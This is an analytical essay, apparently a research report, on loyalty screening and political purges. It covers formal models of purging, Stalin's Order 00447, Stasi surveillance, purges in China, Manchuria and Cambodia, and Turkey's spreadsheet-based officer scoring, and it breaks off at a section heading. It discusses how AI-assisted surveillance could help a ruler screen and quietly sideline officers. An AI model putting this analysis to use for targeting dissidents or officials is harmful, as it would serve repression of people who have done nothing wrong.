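Harsher punishment triples the number of successful tasks, from 60 to 180. It doesn't change the loyalty of the workforce if the newcomers are no more loyal than the original staff, and it lowers loyalty if they are more loyal, because a larger number of disloyal officials keep posts that newcomers could have filled. When the newcomers are good enough and the ruler loses little enough by purging, the ruler starts to remove officials who succeed as well as those who fail.

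These results weaken the claim that base rates limit rulers. A test that mostly flags loyal people is bad at selecting whom to remove, but a purge can still benefit the ruler if it makes everyone who remains work harder. Montagnes and Wolton find the same pattern when the ruler cares about staying in office instead of performance.

But the benefit depends on people being able to avoid punishment by working harder. In the model, the threat motivates officials less as their risk of being purged despite success grows. A loyalty test that flags 5 per cent of loyal officers whatever they do gives them no reason to try harder. Montagnes and Wolton leave out purges based on visible traits such as religion or ethnicity. A score that relied heavily on birthplace or relatives abroad would also give officers little reason to try harder, since they can change neither.

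Another of their results is that, up to a point, each increase in violence brings the ruler a larger benefit than the last. If purging becomes slightly easier, or the prisons and police units it requires become slightly cheaper to build, both the number of people purged and the violence used against them can therefore jump suddenly. A ruler who has purged mildly for years may not keep doing so once a technology makes purging slightly easier.

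### When everyone behaves

Accurate detection can also defeat the purpose of a purge. *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?* (Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, 2025) models a ruler whose officials may be honest or corrupt and, separately, loyal or disloyal. Officials choose whether to steal public money and how hard to work. If the ruler can detect theft easily, nobody steals while the campaign lasts, and a mass purge then always increases the share of corrupt people in the system.

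The detector works so well that corrupt officials behave exactly like honest ones for the moment, and it can no longer tell the two groups apart. The ruler then has to choose whom to remove on some other basis, such as the quality of their work. This favours the corrupt, probably because a post is worth more to someone who plans to steal from it later, so they work harder to keep it.

Wolton and colleagues also find that an anti-corruption campaign can turn into an ideological purge, and they use their model to reinterpret Xi's campaign in China. An article in China Leadership Monitor suggests that Xi, having dealt with the most dangerous threats from inside the party, may now be using its disciplinary system to enforce political obedience. Revisions of the disciplinary code in 2015, 2018 and 2023 greatly expanded the list of political offences. This fits the model, but a ruler who had wanted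 political control from the start might have done the same.

The theorem is about detecting corruption, and it may not carry over fully to disloyalty. Still, officers who knew that software read every message could all start to write like loyal ones. That would help a ruler who mainly wanted to prevent plots, since plotters who dare not write to one another find it harder to organise. But officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd could write loyal messages until the order came, so reading their messages would not help the ruler find them. To purge them in advance, the ruler would have to rely on something else, such as where they grew up or who had promoted them.

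## Have rulers knowingly purged the innocent, and does better information restrain them?

In 1937 and 1938, Soviet police chose most of their victims by personal history. Someone who had owned a prosperous farm, served the tsar or belonged to a rival party could be shot for it. Archives that opened in the 1990s let historians check whether Stalin's regime killed innocent people by mistake or accepted their deaths in advance.

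Disloyalty in these records covers far more than defection. Most victims held no office, and the regime counted many as enemies because of who they were, regardless of what they had done. The records are still relevant to loyalty screening because they show how a ruler no court could stop treated false positives.

### How Order 00447 worked

On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent regional party secretaries a secret telegram giving them five days to report how many people in their regions they proposed to shoot and how many to deport. Nikolai Yezhov, head of the security police (the NKVD), issued detailed instructions on 30 July as Order 00447. Gregory (2008), in *Lenin's Brain and Other Tales from the Secret Soviet Archives*, goes through the order section by section.

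The order listed nine groups of enemies, including former kulaks (better-off peasants) who had already served their sentences, members of other parties, former tsarist officials, religious activists and livestock thieves. To find them, the police could search card catalogues of internal passports, criminal records and people expelled from the party. It put the "most dangerous" in a first category, to be shot, and the rest in a second, to be sent to camps or prisons for eight to ten years.

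Each region received a limit for both categories, and the Gulag camps had a limit of 10,000 executions of existing prisoners. The limits totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. Yezhov allowed four months, which meant 883 executions and 2,240 prison sentences every working day.

NKVD teams arrested and interrogated the suspects, wrote the files and carried out the shootings. They needed no evidence beyond a confession, which they usually got by torture. One minor official confessed to plotting Stalin's assassination with people she had never met. The files went to a troika, a panel of three headed by an NKVD officer, which approved the sentence the team had recommended. The accused did not attend, had no defender and could not appeal. Leningrad's troika condemned 658 people to death on 9 October 1937 alone. By 1938 a file might hold only a name, an address, an occupation and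 a one-line charge.

Yezhov set the limits before anyone had investigated individual cases, so a better test could have done little for the innocent. Suppose a region had 100 real plotters and a limit of 1,000. Even a perfect test would find only 100 plotters, so an NKVD chief who filled the limit would have to condemn 900 people who had plotted nothing.

### Requests for higher limits

The order barred regions from exceeding their limits on their own authority but invited them to request increases, and many requests soon followed. Gregory and colleagues give the totals up to November 1938. By then the Politburo, the party's highest committee, did whatever Stalin wanted.

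| | Executions | Prison sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases from the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases from the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| Final limits | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Actual sentences | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

The troikas passed five times as many death sentences as the original order had allowed, and about 31,000 more than the final limits. More recent research puts the number of people shot under the order at 443,220, according to *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, a web page from The Dmitriev Affair adapted from an article by the historian Nicolas Werth.

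Local officers had good reason to ask for more. An officer who released a suspect could face arrest if a colleague later "proved" that person an enemy, while condemning an innocent person carried little risk. Yezhov replaced the NKVD chief in Ukraine, who had arrested 160,000 people, with someone more fanatical. Interrogations also kept producing new names. One suspect in Novosibirsk implicated five other supposed conspirators. If each person named had implicated five more, the third round would have added 125 suspects.

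Despite these pressures, Stalin had several chances to end the terror. He may not have chosen every increase the NKVD approved, but he could have stopped them much sooner. Under a decision of 31 January 1938, in the Bukovsky Archive's *31 january 1938 pb 5748* (2017), the troikas in most regions had to finish by 15 February, while others received new limits and carried on. In November 1938 a single decree ended both the troikas and the mass arrests. Security-police arrests fell from 638,509 that year to 44,731 in 1939, according to Gulag Online's *The scale of Soviet political terror*.

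### What Stalin and Yezhov said about the innocent

Some of the famous remarks suggesting that rulers deliberately killed innocent people are poorly sourced. The best documented is Stalin's "five percent rule", which Gregory and colleagues take from a published collection of archive documents. Stalin told citizens to report anything suspicious at work, because reports that were right "maybe only 5 percent of the time" were still useful. He would thus accept a positive predictive value of 5 per cent, or 19 false reports for every true one. But he was talking about reports, which need not lead to executions.

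In a harsher version, Stalin says the goal is achieved even if only 5 per cent of those killed are enemies. The paper's only source for this is a 2003 history by Jörg Baberowski, so the quotation is weak evidence. Yezhov's supposed remark that it is better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape is also weak evidence. The paper takes it from a 2003 biography by Simon Sebag Montefiore, and popular accounts such as Communist Crimes' *Case Studies* repeat it.

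In July 1937 Yezhov said that if the operation shot an extra thousand people, it was "not such a big deal". Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov report the remark in their scholarly biography of him.

Stalin also reasoned in a way that no evidence of loyalty could refute. In early 1937 he told the party's Central Committee that spies had gone unnoticed because officials trusted people's reputations and past service. The introduction to *Stalin on Deficiencies in Party Work* (1937), an English text of the speech, explains that by this logic, seeing no conspiracy proved only that vigilance was weak. A ruler who reasons this way will never conclude that the base rate of disloyalty is low, however few plots the police find.

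How the regime handled complaints is better evidence than any of these remarks. When it attacked the kulaks in 1930, the Politburo objected that local officials were also seizing the farms of "middle" peasants, and warned that this would make it harder to collectivise agriculture. The police checked tax records for people who said they had been wrongly classed as kulaks. In the later terror, relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting someone's innocence, but the regime set up no commission to look into them. Stalin's government could evidently recognise false positives and correct some of them when they threatened a policy it cared about, but in 1937 it chose not to.

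### The party elite and the national minorities

Stalin's purge of the party elite was much smaller but closer to what a modern loyalty screener would do. Of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress, the police arrested 1,108 for counter-revolutionary crimes, and the regime executed 848. Even if only half of those arrests were correct, 554 delegates, or 28 per cent of the congress, would have been working against the state.

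Yezhov also ordered operations against national minorities and people with foreign ties, who Stalin suspected would help an invader. The Dmitriev Affair gives figures for the four best-known operations. The Harbin operation targeted former staff of a railway in Manchuria, whom the NKVD accused of working for Japan.

| Operation | Arrested | Shot | Share of arrested who were shot |
|---|---|---|---|
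| Polish | 143,810 | 111,071 | 77% |
| German | 56,747 | 41,898 | 74% |
| Harbin | 49,470 | 31,226 | 63% |
| Latvian | 22,353 | 16,575 | 74% |

These operations had no numerical limits, and nationality or a foreign connection could be enough to condemn someone. An officer told one man that the NKVD had nothing against him, but he had to sign a confession because he was a Pole. The NKVD applied even this simple test badly. In the Perm region it arrested 4,142 people in the German operation, and only 390 were later shown to be German.

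Under another order, the regime punished women for being married to "enemies of the people". It convicted almost 40,000 wives, though according to Gregory it exempted those who had turned in their husbands.

### Do three waves of terror fit the model?

Gregory and colleagues compare their model with three waves of repression. The model predicts more victims when there seem to be more enemies, when the police are worse at identifying them, or when the ruler feels less secure. The table's victim figures include only people the regime shot or imprisoned, and exclude the far larger number of peasants it deported in 1930.

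| | Campaign against kulaks, 1930 | Order 00447, 1937–38 | National operations, 1937–38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies Stalin saw | About 3% of rural households | Many, poorly defined | Many, in particular minorities |
| How easily police could identify them | Fairly easily | With difficulty | Very easily |
| Central limit | 60,000 | 268,950 | None |
| Shot or imprisoned | About 65,000 | 767,397 | 343,731 |

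The police had far more information in 1937 than in 1930, including reports from about 500,000 informants, but Gregory and colleagues argue that they were worse at identifying enemies. In 1930 they could recognise kulaks by their land and livestock, whereas in 1937 Order 00447 described its targets with vague labels such as "socially dangerous elements". The police relied on denunciations they could not check and names they had extracted by torture, and NKVD officers sometimes picked victims because they wanted their flats.

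The comparison tests the model only weakly. It uses three quantities to explain three cases, and the researchers had to estimate all three quantities from the history itself. They are also inconsistent about Stalin's insecurity, describing him as more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which should mean fewer victims under the model, but then listing 1937 among his periods of high insecurity. They claim only that the three waves are consistent with the model.

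About a third of the people the police arrested in 1930 were executed or imprisoned, compared with 85 per cent in 1937. In the paper's version of the model for arrests, the police pick people at random, enemies are a minority, and labels are right more than half the time. The police would therefore always label fewer than half of those arrested as enemies, so the model can't account for the 1937 figure. That figure suggests that by 1937 the regime was treating whatever had led to an arrest as enough for a conviction.

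The quality of the information behind the national operations also depends on how an enemy is defined. The paper rates it as extremely good because passports recorded nationality, but this counts every Pole as a correctly identified enemy. If an enemy is someone who would spy or help an invader, a passport entry is very poor evidence, and most of the people condemned on that basis were probably innocent.

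### Other explanations for the terror

Many historians emphasise the fear of war. Jansen and Petrov (2002), in *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, write that Stalin wanted to remove the social base of a potential "fifth column", people who would help an invader from inside the country. This fits the national operations well, since many of the targets lived near the borders or worked in defence factories. It also fits the decision theory, because leaving an enemy free is more dangerous when war is approaching. It is less clear how the fear of war explains why livestock thieves were also shot.

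Others think regional officials pushed Stalin into it. Their many requests for higher limits support this view, as does an offer on 8 July 1937 from the NKVD chief in Western Siberia to take on 10,924 people in the first category and 15,036 in the second. But Moscow gave him limits of only 5,000 and 12,000, and it had refused similar requests in 1930. If regional party secretaries did start the terror, they badly misjudged it, since all but two of them died in it. Regional pressure probably explains the growth in numbers better than it explains why the killing began.

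A third view is that terror was an end in itself. The textbook *A History of Western Society* reports that some scholars argue a totalitarian state must always be fighting enemies, real or imaginary. But terror meant to frighten the public should be visible, and Stalin kept the mass operations secret. Officials told the families of executed prisoners that their relatives were serving prison sentences.

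The secrecy was far from complete. In December 1938 an ordinary citizen wrote to the Central Committee that the NKVD had arrested and exiled hundreds of thousands of "absolutely innocent, honest people" and that hardly a home in the country had been spared (Chernousov, 1938, *Letter on the Removal of Ezhov*). So the arrests could have frightened people, but a regime that mainly wanted to spread fear had no need to hide the executions.

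These explanations differ on why Stalin purged so many people, but none requires him to have believed that nearly all the victims were guilty.

### More informers, fewer prisoners

If frightened rulers condemn more people because their information is poor, better information should let them condemn fewer. Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, tested this in East Germany, where the Stasi had one informant for every 89 citizens in the 1980s. The study mostly concerns ordinary citizens whom the Stasi suspected of disloyal, "negative-hostile" attitudes.

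Steinert expects the effect of surveillance to depend on what the ruler wants. A regime that wants total control, such as East Germany in his account, punishes doubtful cases for fear of missing an opponent, so more information lets it leave some people alone. A regime that mainly wants to keep its costs down punishes only confirmed opponents, so more information leads it to punish more people. The first regime corresponds to a ruler who already purges on weak evidence, and the second to one who holds back for lack of evidence.

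The study compares East German counties between 1983 and 1988. Steinert measured surveillance as informants per resident and as informants per person under investigation. He looked at how many people from each county went to prison under political laws the following year. Because the Stasi sent more informants to places with more dissent, he controlled for the number of people it had already registered as opponents, as well as for local economic conditions and earlier protests.

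Counties with more informants had fewer political prisoners on both measures. Moving from low to high infiltration was associated with about five fewer imprisonments on average. The result held when he accounted for phone tapping and for people leaving the country, and when he excluded Leipzig in 1988, which had an exceptionally high number of prisoners.

Part of the reason may be that the Stasi used other methods where it had more informants. In one, which it called *Zersetzung* (decomposition), agents sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, spread rumours inside dissident groups, moved belongings around in targets' flats and pressed their employers to demote them. Several victims killed themselves. Counties with more informants per resident had more recorded operations of this kind, although this finding was weaker and lost statistical significance in some of Steinert's checks.

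### What the East German figures can show

The study counts prisoners but does not record which were innocent by the Stasi's own standards. Prison numbers could have fallen because the Stasi stopped locking up harmless people, or because it was harassing real opponents at home instead of imprisoning them. Only the first would mean fewer false positives. Steinert finds evidence consistent with both but cannot say how much each contributed.

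People may also have kept quieter where there were more informants. Steinert doubts this, because most East Germans learned who had spied on them only after the regime fell, and a former political prisoner he interviewed hadn't known which colleagues were informants. But people could sense that a workplace was dangerous without knowing who was informing. Steinert accepts that self-censorship may explain part of the result.

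Another problem is that the study mostly compares different counties, because the number of informants hardly changed within each county over these years. A local Stasi chief who liked using informants may simply have disliked using prison. Steinert tried to account for such hidden differences by using the strength of West German television signals, which affected how many informants the Stasi placed in an area. That analysis gave a similar result, but it assumes that television affected imprisonment only through the Stasi's spying and its view of local dissent, which is hard to verify.

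Steinert also suggests that better surveillance helps explain why communist regimes imprisoned and killed fewer people after Stalin. That may be true, but Stalin's death also removed the man who had ordered the mass operations. East Germany had so many informants that the finding might apply only to states that already know a great deal about their people. Other researchers whom Steinert cites find that surveillance is associated with more repression across dictatorships.

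### Better information in the hands of a ruler with AI

AI could give a ruler something like the Stasi's knowledge of every officer without an informant in each barracks. If the ruler already dismisses people on vague suspicion, Steinert's results suggest that this knowledge would let some loyal officers keep their jobs. It would also help the ruler deal with disloyal officers more quietly, by moving a colonel away from friends, blocking a promotion or using a debt as leverage.

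The software's target matters as much as its accuracy. A system that could detect actual contact with a foreign intelligence service would have spared most of the people in the national operations. One that searched records for foreign relatives would have found them all faster and avoided only mistakes like those in Perm. Better information would also save few people from a ruler who, like Stalin, sets quotas before looking for suspects.

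Where AI reduces the number of innocent victims, it may also make the ruler harder to remove. Fewer arrests give people less reason to protest, and opponents who lose their careers or friends but are not arrested find it harder to prove that the state is responsible. Foreign governments that judge a regime by how many political prisoners it holds might mistake tighter control for reform.

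## Can purging loyal people create the disloyalty it is meant to remove?

An officer's loyalty can depend on what the ruler does, though the calculations so far have mostly treated it as fixed. Spying and plotting are choices, and an officer considering them will notice what happens to people who stay loyal. If the security service punishes loyal and disloyal officers alike, staying loyal gives an officer no protection.

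### The officer's choice

Suppose an officer would gain *G* by defecting, for example by selling secrets or joining a plot, and would lose *K* if punished. The ruler punishes everyone the test flags. It flags a disloyal officer with probability *s*, the sensitivity, and a loyal one with probability *f*, which is one minus the specificity. Defecting is then worth *G* − *s* × *K* on average, and staying loyal is worth −*f* × *K*. Loyalty is the better choice when

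(*s* − *f*) × *K* > *G*

The difference *s* − *f* is Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. Under the army's test, defecting raises an officer's chance of punishment from 5 to 90 per cent, so J is 0.85. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so an officer deciding whether to defect faces the same risks however many colleagues are disloyal.

In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) derive the same quantity for criminal justice and call it the disincentive to commit a crime. Harsher punishment can make up for a bad test unless J is zero, in which case no punishment is harsh enough to deter anyone. To deter defection, the punishment has to be about 1.2 times as large as the gain from defecting when J is 0.85, and ten times as large when J is 0.1.

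### Why a test that accuses the innocent can still deter

Only 15 per cent of the officers flagged by the army's test are disloyal, yet the test gives every officer a strong reason to stay loyal. Conversely, suppose 60 per cent of a garrison would change sides in a crisis, and the ruler shoots one soldier in ten at random. Most of those shot are disloyal, but J is zero because loyal soldiers were just as likely to be shot, so the shootings give no one a reason to stay loyal. Low predictive value and weak deterrence can therefore each occur without the other.

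In the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 staff, improving one even makes the other worse.

| Cut-off | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Share of flagged who are spies | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 16% | 0.5% | 0.64 |
| Middle | 50% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.47 |
| High | 20% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.20 |

The high cut-off produces the most reliable accusations but deters least, since a spy has an 80 per cent chance of passing. A ruler who mainly wants to discourage spying therefore has a reason to lower the cut-off, even though this means accusing more innocent people. Jung and colleagues prove that deterrence is strongest when the ruler convicts whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a guilty person than an innocent one, however rare guilt is. Convicting on weaker evidence than that reduces deterrence.

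The same proof shows why judging people by their background weakens deterrence. Officers with relatives abroad may be more likely to spy, so a service trying to catch spies might use a lower cut-off for them. If it lowered the army's cut-off until it flagged 40 per cent of the loyal officers in this group, it would catch nearly all the disloyal ones under the bell-curve model, but J for the group would fall from 0.85 to 0.60.

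Stalin's quotas took this much further. When police fill a quota by choosing victims by class or nationality, a person's own conduct hardly changes their risk, and J is close to zero. Quotas can also make a good test less useful. If the ruler uses the army's test and then removes a random fifth of the officers who passed, a disloyal officer's chance of removal rises from 90 to 92 per cent and a loyal officer's from 5 to 24 per cent, so J falls to 0.68.

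This reasoning applies only to people who weigh the consequences. Jung and colleagues allow for some people who would never commit a crime and others who always would, and J affects neither group. We can also learn little from this reasoning about soldiers who have not yet decided whether they would fire on a crowd.

### Punishing honest people in a laboratory

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this reasoning on students in Milan. In the main version of the game, each student started with 10 euros and could take another 10 from someone else, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. The students knew how often the system made mistakes. The table gives the results for the first 48 students.

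| Mistakes | Youden's J | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29% |
| Half of thieves escape the fine | 0.5 | 81% |
| Half of honest students pay the fine | 0.5 | 87% |
| A quarter of each | 0.5 | 77% |

Theft was much more common at a J of 0.5 than at a J of 1, whichever kind of mistake caused the fall. Fining honest students seemed to increase theft slightly more than letting thieves escape, and the gap was wider in a second study of 144 students, at 92 per cent against 75. The gap disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to make theft equally tempting in both conditions. It therefore seems to come from ordinary dislike of risk, with no sign of special resentment of injustice.

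Unlike these students, officers have to guess the error rates, and they have far more than 10 euros to lose. Rizzolli and Stanca cite the economist Isaac Ehrlich's objection that convicting an innocent person can strengthen deterrence if other people believe the person was guilty. A regime that publishes convincing confessions might therefore make its test look more accurate than it is. In an army, the people hardest to fool are the armed soldiers who served with the accused.

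### Once an officer expects arrest

The formula assumes that the ruler can punish a defector as easily as anyone else, but an officer who leads a successful revolt or escapes abroad avoids punishment. Suppose an officer believes that the regime will probably arrest and shoot them even if they stay loyal. If a failed revolt also means death, the officer is more likely to survive by revolting whenever the risk of being purged is higher than the risk of the revolt failing. An officer who puts those risks at 60 per cent and 50 per cent would estimate a 40 per cent chance of surviving by staying loyal and a 50 per cent chance by revolting.

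A test can therefore deter plots before it is run but provoke them once it has been. In the army example, 495 loyal officers would have this reason to revolt if they learned their scores before the arrests. Officers who passed might also join them if they expected the next round to be worse. Estimating how often this happens would require historical evidence.

### The Futian mutiny, 1930

In late November 1930 Mao Zedong, who was building a Communist base in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, ordered mass arrests in part of his own forces. According to *Early Communist China* (Suleski and Bays, 1969), his supporters arrested perhaps more than 4,000 officers and men of the 20th Army. They also arrested all but two members of the province's Action Committee, a rival body that followed the party leadership's policy of attacking cities.

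The main charge was membership of the Anti-Bolshevik (AB) Corps, a secret Nationalist organisation. Suleski and Bays treat the Corps as real and describe captured documents that linked five senior Communists to it. Even if all five were guilty and among those arrested, there would be only about one documented suspect for every 800 soldiers. Later research rejects the charge entirely. *Mao versus Local Forces* (2022), a chapter in Joseph Fewsmith's history of the early party, calls the Corps "nonexistent" and describes the torture and killing of hundreds of party members. According to China Unofficial Archives, Dai Xiangqing, a historian at a Communist Party school who began investigating in 1979, also concluded that the case was unjust.

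About a week after the arrests, a political commissar named Liu Di led some 400 men in revolt. They seized the 20th Army's commander, marched to the town of Futian and freed about 20 members of the Action Committee. Liu Di had not been arrested, but one of Mao's men had reportedly suggested to him that the arrests were political, so he may have expected to be next. Suleski and Bays think it more likely that he sided with the committee in its dispute with Mao. The two motives are compatible, since a policy dispute becomes much more dangerous once one side starts arresting the other.

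The purge seems to have led Mao's political opponents to take up arms. Before the arrests, the committee had opposed him through the party's normal procedures. The mutineers called for Mao's overthrow but not the party's. They declared their support for three other Communist commanders and sent a representative to the party leadership in Shanghai.

The party continued the purge after the mutiny. According to China Unofficial Archives, it executed more than 700 officers after the mutiny, and 70,000 people as the hunt for the AB Corps spread. These figures are uncertain. Suleski (1982), in *The Futian Incident Reconsidered*, points out that one Taiwanese history gives both 1,500 and more than 5,200 executions, and assumes that everyone captured died, although some spent years in prison. Fewsmith (2022), in *The Logic of Sufan*, describes how an attempt to calm things down soon failed and new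 leaders who needed soldiers and money revived the campaign. In Eyuwan, another Communist base, a purge struck more than a thousand officers and political officials, according to Chi-Hsi Hu.

A mutiny can also look like proof that the purge was right. A ruler who counts the 400 mutineers as enemies he failed to find will conclude that he arrested too few people.

### Korean communists in Manchuria, 1932–36

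The Chinese Communist Party's purge of its Korean members in Manchuria had even less evidence behind it. Koreans made up more than 90 per cent of the party there. In February 1932 a group of Korean migrants founded the Minsaengdan, which asked the Japanese occupiers for limited self-rule. The group dissolved that October without getting it. The party still spent the next few years hunting for secret Minsaengdan members, expelling more than 1,000 Koreans and killing about 500.

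Some Koreans may have worked for Japan in other ways, but the organisation no longer existed, so it can't have had many active agents. Interrogators tortured people for knowing a suspect, and support for Korean independence could count as a sign of treason. The purge killed more Korean revolutionaries and supporters than Japan's campaign against the communists in the region did.

Many Korean communists responded by hunting suspects with extra zeal to prove their own loyalty. This made sense if accusing others lowered a person's own risk, but it meant the purge rewarded denunciation instead of loyalty. Some people fled, but there was no large revolt. Most of the accused had joined the party to fight Japan, so going over to the Japanese would have meant giving up their cause.

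The party also lost authority to someone it had arrested and later cleared, Kim Il Sung, the future ruler of North Korea. He and his fellow guerrillas wrote in their memoirs that he seized and burned the purge committee's files, and that people who had fled the purge rallied around him. The memoirs flatter Kim, but the story is plausible, because destroying the files would have given suspects a safety that loyalty to the party had not.

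### Cambodia's Eastern Zone, 1978

The Khmer Rouge purge of eastern Cambodia went furthest towards creating the enemy it was supposed to remove. Pol Pot, the regime's leader, distrusted the officials and soldiers of the Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam and whose leaders had closer ties to the Vietnamese. In 1978 he sent in troops from other regions. They attacked the zone's party, army and population, killing an estimated 250,000 of its 1.5 million people in six months.

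The evidence against most victims was that they came from the east. The regime deported many of them to other regions and made them wear blue scarves, which identified them for execution. Good conduct did almost nothing to protect anyone wearing the scarf. One witness said all 3,000 easterners on a train were killed when it reached Battambang, in the west.

So Phim, the zone's commander, reportedly still hoped to appeal to Pol Pot in person, and killed himself in June as troops closed in. Some of his officers fought back and escaped to Vietnam. One of them, Heng Samrin, joined Hun Sen and others who had fled earlier purges. Heng Samrin became head of state when Vietnamese forces captured Phnom Penh in January 1979, and Hun Sen later became prime minister.

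Vietnam's army did most of the fighting, and it might have invaded even without the purge, since the two countries were already at war along the border. But the purge gave Vietnam experienced Cambodian allies who could form a government. Some of them may have been unreliable from Pol Pot's point of view before 1978, but after the massacres none of them could safely remain loyal.

### Purges that provoked no revolt

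Futian and the Eastern Zone are well known partly because people fought back, so they are weak evidence of how often purges cause revolts. Many purges do not cause one. Stalin's police arrested most of the delegates to the 1934 party congress without provoking an uprising, and the army's commanders did not revolt either, although they had troops. In Inner Mongolia, officials accused or persecuted more than a million people in the late 1960s over a supposed separatist party. At least 16,000 died, but no armed uprising seems to have followed.

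The Soviet case shows why a J near zero is not enough to cause a revolt. Eventually 56 per cent of the delegates were arrested, but a delegate acting alone would almost certainly have failed to overthrow Stalin. Success required allies, and anyone who looked for them might approach an informer. The police also arrested people one at a time, often before they knew they were under suspicion. Escape was occasionally possible. Genrikh Lyushkov, the security police chief in the Soviet Far East, crossed into Japanese-held Manchuria in June 1938 because he expected to be arrested himself.

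The Chinese Communists' spy hunt of 1943 at Yan'an, their wartime headquarters, ended differently. Kang Sheng, the party's security chief, looked for Nationalist agents among officials and students, many of whom had come from Nationalist areas. His interrogators forced people to confess, and within about two weeks in July they found some 1,400 supposed spies. Most were innocent. The leadership then ordered investigators to kill nobody and arrest only a minority of suspects. It later withdrew most of the accusations, and Mao apologised.

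Some of the accused at Yan'an killed themselves, but there was no mutiny. One likely reason is that the accused could hope to survive and be cleared, which made waiting safer than revolt. Another is that most of them had no troops. The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most.

| Purge | Did people at risk command troops? | Was there a refuge? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
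| Futian, 1930 | Yes | Across a nearby river | Mutiny by about 400 men |
| Manchuria, 1932–36 | Some did | Little outside Japanese control | Flight, but no large revolt |
| Soviet elite, 1937–38 | Some did | Almost none | A few individual defections |
| Yan'an, 1943 | Few did | Mainly Nationalist territory | No revolt |
| Eastern Zone, 1978 | Yes | Vietnam | Armed resistance and flight |

The two armed revolts happened where commanders had some warning and their soldiers had somewhere to go. This suggests that a ruler can punish innocent people without provoking a revolt if he keeps them isolated, even when the punishments give nobody a reason to be loyal. Five cases can't establish a rule, though, especially since the purges also differed in size and cruelty.

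### When watching people makes them resist

Recent models suggest that surveillance and mistaken arrests can each increase dissent. Roy's *Discrimination, Repression and the Index of Human Rights in an Autocracy* models an autocrat fighting an insurgency with faulty intelligence. Citizens choose whether to rebel, and anyone the government arrests loses everything, so a higher risk of wrongful arrest makes loyalty less valuable. The autocrat still gives no weight to human rights violations. If the majority group is large enough, he arrests people from the minority at a higher rate even when the majority supplies more of the rebels. Roy also cites research on India suggesting that looser human rights standards may make insurgencies harder to defeat.

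Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* (American Journal of Political Science) examines a government that watches citizens to learn how they feel about its rule. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them into silence. But if they have access to public information, surveillance can also give them a reason to protest together, because they know the government is paying attention. This coordination distorts what the government learns and reduces the repression citizens can expect. Whether better surveillance technology works therefore depends partly on what people expect the government to do with it. Army officers have less scope than citizens to protest together, since an army usually treats open collective protest as mutiny.

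Evidence from communist Poland also suggests that surveillance can provoke open opposition. Towns and villages in Upper Silesia with more secret police officers had more strikes by the Solidarity trade union in the 1980s, though less sabotage. Surveillance made people angry, and because anyone might be an informer, dissidents had a reason to prove publicly that they were not. One dissident went on hunger strike to counter rumours that he was a spy.

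Digital surveillance may cause less of this reaction. Xu (2023) finds that it suppresses political participation in China, and argues that it can expand quickly with little resistance because people hardly notice it. Software that reads officers' messages would also be hard to notice, and would not require them to inform on one another. But if the ruler acts on the scores, officers will still notice which colleagues disappear and judge from that whether loyalty would have saved them.

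## What happened when Turkey scored its officers by algorithm?

After the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, Turkey's navy scored serving and retired officers for disloyalty and used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. The scoring tool, which officials called the FETÖ-Meter, was only an Excel spreadsheet, but it is the closest known precedent for AI loyalty screening.

FETÖ is the government's name for the Gülen movement, the followers of the Muslim cleric Fethullah Gülen, who lived in the United States and died in 2024. Gülen had been an ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, but Erdoğan turned on the movement after corruption investigations in 2013 implicated people close to him. The government blames the movement for the coup attempt, which killed about 250 people, but the movement denies any part in it.

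Disloyalty here therefore mostly means a suspected link to the movement, which an officer could have had without ever plotting or disobeying an order.

### How the score worked

Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who ran the navy's personnel department, designed the system and chose the staff of the unit that operated it. The unit opened in September 2016. The fullest account of its work is *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch.

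The unit collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions. Yaycı said this was "really easy", because a written request was enough. The data included 19 million lines of banking records, and call and internet records for about a million phone numbers. The unit examined at least 810,000 people. This was more than the armed forces employed, because the unit also covered retired officers and relatives.

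In 2018 the pro-government journalist Nedim Şener published the unit's scorecard, and Yaycı confirmed it was genuine. It had 58 main criteria and more than 200 secondary ones. Yaycı later gave the numbers as 97 and about 290, while Güven, a journalist writing for Turkish Minute, gave 78 and 253. The list probably changed over time. The published criteria included:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
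| Using or downloading ByLock, an encrypted messaging app | 4.000 |
| Donating to an organisation the government later closed | 3.000 |
| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.800–3.000 |
| Belonging to a union or association the government later closed | 2.000 |
| Having a relative dismissed by emergency decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| Having an account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement | 0.050–2.000 |
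| Having a relative with an account at Bank Asya | 0.001–1.000 |
| Getting divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |

An officer could therefore get more points for downloading an app than for taking part in the coup attempt.

The total placed each person in one of four bands. The unit monitored people with less than 1 point and thoroughly investigated those with 1 to 1.999. A score of 2 to 2.999 meant suspension or dismissal, and a score of 3 or more meant dismissal. Yaycı said the highest possible score was ten, but the points for ByLock, a donation and a long pre-trial detention already add up to 11, so there must have been some cap or adjustment.

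The system had no score band that cleared an officer. Şener wrote that it was "almost impossible" to score zero, and that the authorities had investigated even people who did. The system's specificity was therefore close to zero at the cut-off for monitoring, but it is unknown at the cut-offs for dismissal.

### Why good grades counted against an officer

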